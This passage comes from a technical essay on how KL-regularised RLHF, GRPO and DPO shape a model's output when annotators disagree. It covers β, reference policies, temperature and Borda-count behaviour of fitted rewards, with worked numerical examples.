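½ × [ 1 − β/γ + √( (1 − β/γ)² + 4ρβ/γ ) ]

If preferences split 80/20 in favour of response A, the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and β = 0.04 (a former default in a popular training library), then γ = 0.6 and β/γ = 0.067. GRPO then gives A 96.8% of the outputs and the minority response 3.2%. Standard RLHF with the same β would raise the preference odds to the 25th power and leave the minority response with less than one output in a trillion.

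That calculation assumes a fresh human judgement decides each comparison. Training normally uses a fitted reward model, which scores A above B every time, so γ is 1 however small the majority. In very large groups, the result also depends only on β and the reference. The table gives the majority response's probability at β = 0.04 with an even reference.

| Training method | 51/49 split | 80/20 split |
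|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 73.1% | Over 99.9999% |
| GRPO, groups of two, fresh human judgements | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| GRPO, groups of two, fitted reward model | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GRPO, very large groups, fitted reward model | 99.96% | 99.96% |

GRPO with a reward model is less extreme than standard RLHF on lopsided questions and far more extreme on close ones, because it treats a majority of 51% exactly like a majority of 99%. This is a serious defect for anyone concerned about disagreement, since the size of the fitted reward gap reflects how divided people are and the normalisation removes it.

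Vojnovic and Yun show that dropping the division by the standard deviation and correcting the penalty restores the standard form of the optimum. Some current work, such as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), makes the first change, subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

The training objective, like normalisation, can make the same nominal β have different effects on different prompts. Matrenok and colleagues studied training that rewards the chance of at least one success in k attempts. They proved that its optimum is the same as for ordinary training with β replaced by β / (k(1 − P)^(k−1)), where P is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, the effective value is 0.17 on a prompt that the optimal policy solves 10% of the time and 125 on one that it solves 90% of the time. The penalty therefore keeps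 the policy very close to the reference model on easy prompts but lets it move much further on hard ones.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) names DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as successful examples. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective does not refer to the starting model. How a training run divides probability among the top-scoring responses then depends on the starting point, the optimiser, the clipping and when training stops.

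Without a KL penalty, a policy's outputs can quickly lose variety. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write database queries with no penalty, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its outputs are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. When β instead started at 0.005, then dropped to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving for longer.

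A KL penalty doesn't guarantee stable training. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the reward in a GRPO run with β = 0.001 still crashed to zero around step 900. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a penalty did not consistently prevent such crashes at high learning rates, and *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a β of 0.04 delayed them but substantially reduced accuracy.

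These experiments used tasks with automatically checkable results, where the lower-scoring responses that a model stops producing are usually wrong. They do not support removing the penalty when the reward comes from people with conflicting preferences.

### Why sampling temperature is not a substitute

Lowering the sampling temperature also makes a model more deterministic, but it doesn't have the same effect as lowering β.

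A temperature of 0.5 applied to whole responses squares each response's probability and rescales the results. This sharpens the influence of both the reference and the preferences. With an 80/20 preference split in favour of A, a 10/90 reference and β = 1, A gets 30.8% of the outputs. Halving β squares only the preference odds and raises A's share to 64%. Halving the temperature instead squares A's output odds, from 4/9 to 16/81, and lowers its share to 16.5%.

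Generation software, though, rescales the distribution for each token rather than the distribution over whole responses, and this can change which response is most likely. Suppose a model recommends a drink in two tokens. The first is "hot" with probability 0.6 or "iced" with probability 0.4. After "hot" comes "coffee" with probability 0.6 or "tea" with probability 0.4, while "iced" is always followed by "coffee".

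| Response | Trained policy | Whole-response temperature 0.5 | Per-token temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced coffee | 40% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Hot coffee | 36% | 37.3% | 47.9% |
| Hot tea | 24% | 16.6% | 21.3% |

Iced coffee is the most likely response under the trained policy, and sharpening whole responses increases its lead. Per-token sharpening puts hot coffee first, because the choice of first token depends only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, not on how the 0.6 will be split between two drinks. At a temperature of zero, the model would always recommend hot coffee.

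*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that per-token sharpening and whole-response sharpening are not equivalent in general. Compared with whole-response sharpening, per-token sharpening favours first tokens with many moderately likely continuations over those with a few very likely ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to normalisation, which per-token sharpening applies at every token and whole-response sharpening applies once per response. Several methods try to sample from the whole-response version, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the samplers it tested did not match the target distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

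Raising the per-token sampling temperature can't correct a policy trained with too small a β either. With an 80/20 split, an even reference and β = 0.1, a temperature of 10 applied to whole responses would restore the original 80/20 proportions, but the same temperature applied per token would flatten the probabilities at every token and produce gibberish. Slocum and colleagues stopped their tests of per-token sampling at 1.5 because responses beyond that were nearly always nonsensical. They instead change the training objective, giving variety and closeness to the reference separate weights.

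### Removing errors or removing a minority

Whether a small β is a good idea depends on why people disagree. Suppose everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake one time in five. With an even reference, a model trained at β = 1 outputs B 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so about once in a million outputs. Slocum and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, which cancels out individual errors. They suggest that noise in the data may be one reason quality fell when they moved their models closer to proportional output.

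A vote cancels errors only if people make them independently and are right more often than not. If annotators share a bias, sharpening makes it worse. For example, if 60% of them choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one, a model trained with a β of 0.1 gives the wrong answer 98.3% of the time.

Now suppose that 80% of people always prefer A and 20% always prefer B. At β = 0.1, the second group almost never gets the response it wants. If the model always gives A, a randomly chosen person gets their preferred response 80% of the time. If it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the figure falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Proportional output lowers the majority's rate from 100% to 80% and raises the minority's from zero to 20%. Since always giving A produces the higher average satisfaction, the argument for a larger β has to be about fairness to the minority or the value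 of variety.

Real datasets mix both kinds of disagreement, but a single β applies to them all. A value small enough to correct careless labels on arithmetic will also make a model one-sided about income inequality. β could instead differ by prompt, because the optimal policy is separate for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues already train a version of DPO this way, but they set β by how hard the problem is. Setting it by the cause of the disagreement would require an estimate of how much of each split is noise, which most preference datasets can't provide.

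## Choosing the reference policy

In the odds formula, β changes how strongly people's preferences count, but the reference model's odds always enter unchanged. If the reference model favours one response, the trained model inherits that preference, even if nobody shares it.

### Why a perfect reward model is not enough

Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because better data doesn't remove it. Even with a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly, KL-regularised RLHF guarantees proportional output only if β = 1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

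An uneven reference shifts the output odds, and any β other than 1 distorts every preference split except 50/50. These two distortions can cancel on a single prompt. If a response has 10% probability under the reference and 80% support in the preference data, a β of 0.387 gives it an output probability of 80%. But with the same reference and β, a response with 60% support gets only 24%, so the cancellation doesn't carry over to other prompts.

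A bias in the reference policy can also count twice if annotators share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that annotators tend to favour responses that base models find likely, even among equally correct ones. Suppose the reference gives a conventional answer 80% of the time and 80% of annotators prefer it to the alternative. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives that answer 94.1% of the time. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, since the annotators really do prefer it.

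Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference gives one of two responses all the probability and the trained policy does the same. They overstate the problem by counting a 99/1 reference as extreme. If 80% of people prefer the response that the reference gives 1%, the optimal policy gives it 3.9% at β = 1 but 99.99% at β = 0.1. At the values of β that teams normally use, the reference has to be much more lopsided than 99/1 for the policy to favour the less popular response. A reference that lopsided can suppress the response most people prefer, whereas a small β with an even reference can suppress only the one the minority prefers.

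They also suggest that stopping training early reduces the bias somewhat. This helps when β is too small, because the policy passes through moderate splits on its way to an extreme one. It increases the bias when the reference policy is the source. With a 10/90 reference, an 80/20 preference and β = 1, the policy starts at 10% and ends at 30.8%, so stopping earlier leaves it further from 80%.

### How far apart two texts are

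Reference policies commonly favour one whole response over another by far more than 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues measured this in two older models, OPT-1.3B (2022) and Llama-2-7B (2023). For each prompt, they sampled two responses and calculated the first response's share of the pair's combined probability. Under the reference policy, this share was usually close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more spread out, with many pairs somewhere in the middle.

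They aren't sure why, but they suspect length, since a response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially with its length. They report that Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of about 5 after standard RLHF, so it typically gave each token a probability of around one in five. At that rate, 12 or 13 extra tokens make a response about e^20 times less likely.

Length is probably only part of the explanation, though. Suppose the log-probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, or a factor of e). The gap between two 100-token responses then has a standard deviation of about 21 nats, so even responses of equal length would usually differ in probability by a factor of millions.

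So take a reference that favours response B over response A by 20 nats, a factor of about 485 million, while 80% of people prefer A. The preference is worth ln 4 / β nats, and it outweighs the reference only when

β < ln 4 / 20 = 0.069

When the reference leans 20 nats against A, A gets 0.2% of the probability that the two responses share at β = 0.1. With an even reference, it would get 99.9999%. The same β can therefore nearly eliminate the minority's preferred response on one pair and leave the reference's favoured response dominant on another. A small change in β can also reverse the result, since with the 20-nat lean, lowering β from 0.08 to 0.06 raises A's share from 6% to 96%.

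In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation. The rewards were 0.75 and 1, and the reference favoured the lower-reward response by 1.9 nats. Dividing the reward gap by 1.9 gives a predicted switch at β = 0.132, and the more likely response did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The table shows how low β must be for the majority's response to overtake one that the reference favours.

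| Preference split | Lean of 2 nats | Lean of 20 nats | Lean of 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 80/20 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| 95/5 | 1.47 | 0.147 | 0.029 |

DPO often fails to reverse the reference policy's ranking of two responses. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, an older model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Among the pairs where the reference gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, training had reversed the order in fewer than 10% when validation loss was at its lowest. The pairs that were hardest to reverse contained much longer responses.

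They also prove how low the DPO loss on a comparison must go before the model reverses the reference policy's order. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the loss must fall below ln(1 + e^(−βc)). With c = 20 and β = 0.1, it must fall from 0.69 at the start of training to below 0.13. If people split 80/20, the loss at the optimum is 0.22 on the comparisons that the majority's response wins, so even perfect training would leave that pair in the reference's order.

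### Exact texts and equivalent texts

These results concern the probability of exact texts, and it isn't obvious that this matters. Slocum and colleagues mention a person with no strong preference between two synonyms. That person chooses each about equally often, so the reference policy alone determines which word the model uses, and usually nobody is worse off. People more often disagree about the substance of an answer, which a model can express in an enormous number of ways.

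A policy can almost always recommend one option even when a particular text recommending the other is more likely than a particular text recommending the first. Suppose the reference recommends coffee and tea equally often, 80% of people prefer coffee however the model words it, and β = 0.1. Suppose also that a particular short tea recommendation is 20 nats more likely under the reference than a particular long coffee recommendation. After training, the tea text is still about 460 times as likely as the coffee text. Yet the model recommends coffee 99.9999% of the time, because the odds formula also holds for the two groups of texts, and the reference splits evenly between the groups. Comparing only the two texts would therefore wrongly suggest that the reference had outweighed the majority preference.

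This weakens what Xiao and colleagues can conclude from their measurements. Two responses that both recommend coffee would often show the same extreme odds because they use different words. The histograms show that the reference is very uneven between texts, but not that it is uneven between opinions, which it would have to be to silence a viewpoint.

The reference policy's leans look far smaller for opinions. In the five-country survey of preferences, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included a response with traditional values. If every prompt were alike, such responses would make up about 4% of individual samples, a lean of 3.2 nats against them. A traditional answer with 80% support would overtake the rest once β fell below 0.44, and at β = 0.1 it would need only about 58% support. On this rough estimate, a team using a typical β should worry less that the reference will outweigh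 a majority's preference than that the answers other people prefer will almost disappear. At β = 1, where training doesn't exaggerate preferences, the 4% would matter a great deal.

Exact texts do matter when there are few ways to give an answer, as with a multiple-choice letter, a yes or no, or a refusal in stock wording. People can also disagree about which texts belong in the same group. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that models' stories became more alike in overall meaning after post-training but still made logically distinct claims. Whether such a model has lost variety depends on which texts count as equivalent, which the formula doesn't specify.

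### Other divergences

Replacing the KL divergence doesn't remove the reference. Xiao and colleagues consider the whole family of f-divergences, which measure distance by averaging a convex function f of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from the reference. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives an optimum of the form

π(y) = π_ref(y) × g((r(y) − λ)/β)

Here g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Xiao and colleagues omit λ, which is harmless for KL but not for other choices of f. For the usual KL penalty, g is an exponential, which gives the familiar formula. For every f, the formula multiplies by π_ref(y), so two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds. Xiao and colleagues add that every choice except KL distorts preferences even when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

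The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref || π), is a good test. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy under this penalty is β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is greater than the highest reward. The table gives A's probability under forward and reverse KL when 80% of people prefer A.

| Reference | β | Usual (reverse) KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 80% | 75.6% |
| 10/90 against A | 1 | 30.8% | 44.2% |
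| 20 nats against A | 0.1 | 0.2% | 92.8% |

The first row confirms that forward KL fails to match preferences even under ideal conditions. The last row contradicts Xiao and colleagues' further claim that preference collapse continues under any f-divergence. Forward KL only slightly penalises adding responses that the reference almost never produces, so a response with a slightly higher reward can take most of the probability, however unlikely it was. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a response can gain probability even when it starts at exactly zero.

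This can help or hurt, because the high-scoring response could equally be nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. It also holds only at the optimum, which training may not reach. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using responses sampled from that policy, and a run would almost never sample a text that starts out 485 million times less likely than its rival.

### Several reference models

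Averaging over several reference models might reduce the influence of any one model's biases. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimal policy when the penalty is a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each reference. Earlier work had solved only an approximation to this problem.

With the usual direction of KL, the weighted penalties combine into a single KL divergence plus a constant that training can't affect, because the weights sum to 1. The new reference is the weighted geometric mean of the originals, which raises each model's probability for a response to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales. The rest of the formula stays the same. The combined reference's log-odds between two responses are the weighted average of the models' log-odds. If one model leans 20 nats towards B and an equally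 weighted one has no lean, the combined lean is 10 nats, and an 80/20 preference for A prevails below β = 0.139, instead of below 0.069 with the first model alone.

With forward KL, the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. This differs greatly from the geometric mean when the models disagree. Suppose one model gives response A a probability of 50%, the other gives it one in a million, and the weights are equal. The geometric mean gives A about 0.1%, while the ordinary average gives it 25%. If any model gives a response zero probability, the geometric mean does too, whereas the average is zero only if every model gives it zero. A team that adds a reference to bring in a neglected viewpoint may therefore find that the usual penalty nearly eliminates that viewpoint because the other models give it very low probability.

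Averaging across models cancels only the biases that differ between them. For example, all language models multiply token probabilities, so they all make long texts less likely than short ones. Models trained on similar text probably also lean towards many of the same opinions.

### What the reference protects

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the KL penalty into a bonus for the policy's entropy and a term for how likely the policy's outputs are under the reference. If the reference is uniform, giving every output the same probability, the second term is constant and only the entropy bonus remains. At β = 1, the resulting objective is exactly the one that Xiao and colleagues prove will match preferences.

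When Xiao and colleagues tried an even reference, which gives every text the same probability, OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The effect on Llama-2-7B was much smaller, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48. They suggest that the cause is the number of possible texts, nearly all of which are meaningless. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Even if a trillion of those made sense, the meaningless strings would outnumber them by 10^35 to 1. With an even reference and β = 1, sensible text would need a reward advantage of about 81 to make up half of the outputs, whereas an 80/20 preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 1.39. Their eventual remedy is a modified penalty that keeps the usual reference for text to which that reference assigns low probability.

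The reference also limits the damage from a faulty reward. Annotators usually compare samples from the starting model, so the reward model has little training data on other kinds of output. If the reference produces some kind of bad output one time in a million, the reward model must overrate it by 13.8β before it makes up more than half of the policy's outputs. That is an error of 1.38 at β = 0.1, but only 0.14 at β = 0.01.

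Chen and colleagues saw signs of this protection when they weakened the reference's role in the DPO loss. As long as the model's weights stayed near their starting point, ranking more pairs correctly went along with a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4. When the weights moved further away, the rankings kept improving but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the preferred and rejected responses further apart harms the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

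DPO's implied reward is also poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). Some methods drop the reference for this reason, but they then need another way to keep the text fluent.

The KL penalty treats a rare opinion and a rare kind of nonsense alike if the reference policy gives them the same probability. Separating them requires changing the reference, and supervised fine-tuning is the obvious stage at which to do it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed several versions of a model through their training stages. The version trained for long reasoning lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, leaving little for DPO to remove. Another version lost diversity mainly during DPO. A third, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement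 learning, typically kept 94% of the base model's diversity.

Raheja and Pochhi blame overly strong KL penalties for lost variety, which is a fair criticism when the reference is already narrow, because a large β preserves that narrowness. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of the target data, depending on the model and dataset. A team that wants a viewpoint to survive at a large β can therefore include it in the fine-tuning examples at roughly the frequency it wants, then sample the reference before preference training to check that the viewpoint appears about that often.

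## Fitting one reward to people who disagree

The formula for the optimal policy takes the rewards as given, but they have to be fitted to people's choices. With two responses, the fitted rewards can always match the share of people who prefer each one. With three or more responses and people whose tastes differ, usually no set of rewards matches the shares for every pair. The fitted rewards are then a compromise, and whose preferences prevail depends partly on the fitting method.

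### Why a mixed population breaks the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose half of a population is indifferent between responses A, B and C. The other half prefers A to B with odds of 9 to 1 and B to C with the same odds, and therefore A to C with odds of 81 to 1. Each person's preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Across the population, A beats B in 70% of comparisons (the average of 50% and 90%), B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 74.4%. Under a single Bradley–Terry model with the same first two rates, the odds would multiply to (7/3)², or about 5.4, and A would beat C in 84.5% of comparisons.

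*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry users need not be a Bradley–Terry model. In any single Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A have the same product as the probabilities that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. In this population the two products are 0.125 and 0.067, so no single Bradley–Terry model fits it.

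If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best single fit gives A a reward 0.65 higher than B's and B a reward 0.65 higher than C's. This fit underestimates A's win rate against B by about four percentage points and overestimates its win rate against C by about four. The mathematics of the fit requires these two errors to cancel.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Assume that both responses in every comparison come independently from the same distribution D, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. The loss is then

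L(r) = −E[ P(y beats z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

where y and z are the two draws and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns a reward gap into a predicted win rate. Now differentiate with respect to the reward of one response, y. Each opponent z contributes y's predicted win rate against z minus its actual win rate, so the loss is lowest when

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

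The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, the probability that y beats an alternative drawn from the comparison data. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher fitted reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for RLHF with pairs drawn uniformly at random. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to DPO and to any D. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

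Training therefore raises the probability of the response with the highest Borda count by the largest factor relative to the reference model, though that response can still be rare in the output if it was rare enough under the reference model.

The sampling assumption matters because if annotators compare some responses mostly with strong rivals and others mostly with weak ones, the averages run over different opponents, and the fitted ranking need not follow any common Borda count. The assumption of unrestricted scores matters too, because a real reward model uses the same weights for every response. With unrestricted scores, the fitted ranking can't reverse a preference that every annotator shares, but Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can.

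### Strength of preference

Borda count barely reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each person's ranking, averaged across people. Someone who slightly prefers a response to all the others then adds as much to its score as someone who needs it badly.

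One example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, is very valuable to a minority of users and a slight nuisance to the rest. If most annotators come from high-income families, the fitted reward is higher for answers that omit this information, even though including it has the higher average value across users.

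*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a similar example. For 90% of people, response A has a reward of 0.5 and response B has a reward of 1. The other 10% find B offensive and give it −10, against 0.5 for A. The average reward is therefore 0.5 for A and −0.1 for B. But B wins 56% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.24 higher than A's. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β = 0.1, the policy trained on the fitted reward gives B 91.8% of the time. With the same reference and β, the optimal policy for the average reward gives B 0.25% of the time.

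Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, and a mild technical condition holds. Momentary wavering in people's judgments could meet these conditions. They fail when most people mildly like one response and a few hate it, because the departures for that response are distributed differently from those for the others.

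### How the alternatives change the winner

The distribution D appears in the definition of the Borda count, so the fitted ranking depends on which alternatives annotators saw. More data won't remove this dependence. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* illustrates the dependence with two groups of equal size and three responses.

| Response | First group's reward | Second group's reward | Average reward |
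|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B beats A in 50.2% of comparisons, but A beats C in 57.5% and B beats C in only 52.0%. Comparisons with C therefore help A more than B. If A and B make up equal shares of the sampled responses, B has the highest Borda count when C's share is below about 3.7%, and A has the highest when it is above that.

Both fitted leads in this flip are tiny. B leads by 0.004 in the first case and A by 0.0006 in the second, which would hardly affect the policy at β = 0.1. The effect is larger when all three responses are equally common. A then leads by 0.067, and with an even reference and β = 0.1, the policy gives A about twice the probability of B, while the policy that is best for average reward gives B 148 times the probability of A.

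Majority voting on each pair would have ranked these responses in the order of their average rewards, since B beats A and both beat C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can rank responses differently from their average utility, even when the majority favours the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

The alternatives that annotators compare usually come from the starting model, which is also the reference. The reference then affects the outcome twice, as a multiplier in the formula for the optimal policy and through the rewards. If it often produces paraphrases of C, annotators will see more of C, and the reward gap between A and B will change even if nobody's opinion of A or B does. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates in the data. This keeps the rewards stable when someone adds another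 paraphrase, but a team has to choose a similarity measure, and a different one would give different rewards.

### When the compromise has the lowest average reward

A second example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concerns the length of summaries. Three groups of equal size have these rewards:

| Summary | Prefers long | Prefers short | Slightly prefers medium | Average reward |
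|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but people choose it slightly more often than either of the others. Against the short summary, the first and third groups each choose it 73.1% of the time and the second group chooses it 4.7% of the time, an average of 50.3%. The average against the long summary is also 50.3%, and short and long split evenly. The medium summary's fitted reward is therefore ln(0.5032 / 0.4968), or 0.0127, above the other two, even though its average reward is 0.33 below theirs.

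With an even reference, the medium summary's share of the outputs is as follows.

| β | Policy for the fitted reward | Policy for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6% | 26.4% |
| 0.1 | 36.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 64.1% | Under 0.0001% |

At β = 0.1, the main failure is that training barely changes the policy. Strong preferences in opposite directions cancel, so the policy stays close to the even reference instead of almost never producing the medium summary. At β = 0.01, the medium summary's tiny fitted advantage is enough to make it the most common output.

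A single Bradley–Terry model fits these three win rates exactly. Changing how often each length appears in the data wouldn't alter the rewards, and the reward model would be perfectly calibrated on held-out comparisons.

Replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before training would make things much worse here. The medium summary would win 100% of its comparisons instead of 50.3%, and the data would no longer limit how large its fitted lead grows. Halpern and colleagues note that this preprocessing changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

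The medium summary would lose if people's choices were just 4% less sharp (s = 0.96 instead of 1), because σ is almost straight for small reward gaps and flattens out for large ones. When choices are noisy, a person with a gap of 3 moves the win rate nearly three times as much as a person with a gap of 1, but when choices are sharp, both are close to certain and count almost equally. The same effect appears in the example with responses A, B and C, where halving the sharpness under equal sampling puts B ahead of A, in line with their average rewards. More careful annotators can therefore produce a worse ranking, as judged by average reward.

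Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. People who like long summaries choose the long one over the medium one 95% of the time. If they chose it every time, the long summary would have the highest Borda count.

The medium summary may still be a reasonable choice, because it gives everyone a reward of 1, while an even mixture of short and long gives the third group nothing. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, which some people would consider a virtue. But a team would be wrong to think that this maximises average satisfaction.

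### Survey data and mixed instructions

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tests whether real opinions have this structure, using surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). The paper divides the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with neither leaning (7%), and infers each group's rewards from its answers.

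When every option was sampled equally often, option C had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. Option D had the highest average reward. Republicans ranked it first, and those with neither leaning ranked it second. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to remove C from first place.

The researchers chose that question as an illustration, so their count across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys is more informative. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them (20%) and the top choice in 136 (9%). In half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The choice of alternatives therefore didn't matter for most questions, but the exceptions are too common to ignore. These comparisons are simulated, however. The respondents described themselves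 and never compared two texts, and the calculation assumes that everyone with the same political leaning has the same rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested actual reward models on a different kind of disagreement. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, annotators judged some comparisons by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, but the input to an ordinary reward model doesn't include which instruction applied. The researchers compared the models' scores for pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both did so in 25.1%, a trade-off between the two instructions that nobody had chosen.

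### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal average reward

A better fitting method can't recover the average reward, because populations with different average rewards can produce the same choice data. For example, two populations might each choose A over B 60% of the time. If everyone in the first prefers A by 0.41, the average reward favours A by 0.41. If 80% of the second prefer A by 1.10 and 20% prefer B by 6, the average reward favours B by 0.32.

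If each person answers once and anonymously, the data from the two populations look the same. Standard training with an even reference and β = 0.1 therefore gives A 98.3% of the outputs in both cases. That is the best policy for average reward in the first population, but in the second the best policy gives A only 3.8%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data when people always choose the response they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to any continuous relationship between rewards and choices. One of its proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 10, and adds enough indifferent people that the original members make up only a tenth of the total. The average reward of every response is unchanged, but if everyone originally preferred A by 1, A's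 win rate falls from 73% to 55%. Using 100 instead of 10 lowers it to 50.5%. Every ranking by average reward is thus compatible with data arbitrarily close to an even split on every pair, so a method would have to recover the ranking from tiny differences in win rates.

According to Halpern and colleagues, averaging people's choices is equivalent to averaging their rewards only if choice probabilities depend linearly on reward gaps.

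*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a reason to aim for average reward. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, so a sensible rule for combining people's rewards should be unaffected by it. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person does not, because adding 10 to one person's rewards can change who is worst off. Among weighted sums, the natural choice is to weight everyone equally.

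However, averaging rewards gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more. A person with a reward gap of 6 between two responses chooses the same one 99.75% of the time. They may feel strongly or just answer carefully, since comparisons reveal only the product of how strong their preference is and how sharply their choices follow it.

With stronger assumptions, researchers can learn the average reward from one comparison per person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features, pictured as an arrow. They assume that everyone's arrow has the same length, that people always choose the response they value more, and that researchers can find a pair of responses that differ in any given direction. If a person compares a random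 pair, the direction from the loser to the winner points, on average, along that person's arrow. Averaging these directions over many people gives the average arrow, and so the average reward of every response.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because assuming equal arrow lengths rules out a population in which a tenth of the people care ten times as much and the rest don't care at all. That assumption seems safer for the tone of an email than for advice on paying for college.

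### What a second answer from the same person adds

Even if the vectors representing people's tastes all have the same length, one comparison per person isn't enough to tell how much people differ. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, including when people's choices are noisy.

In the summary example, if one person compared the medium and short summaries twice, wavering independently each time, the probability of choosing the medium one both times would be 35.7% on average. If two different people each compared them once, the probability that both would choose the medium one would be 25.3%. As with the 80/20 populations earlier, the difference between these probabilities measures how much of the disagreement persists across repeated comparisons.

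*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes recording which two judgments came from the same annotator, even if they concern different prompts. A model trained on these linked judgments can estimate how often one person would make the same choice twice on a given pair of responses, without anyone having to judge the same pair twice. The method uses this to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then adds a correction for that variance to the DPO loss.

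In a simulation with three groups and 40 possible responses, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. But the correction is an approximation and can fail when tastes differ greatly. In the summary example, it moves the medium summary's fitted lead in the wrong direction, from 0.013 to about 0.022.

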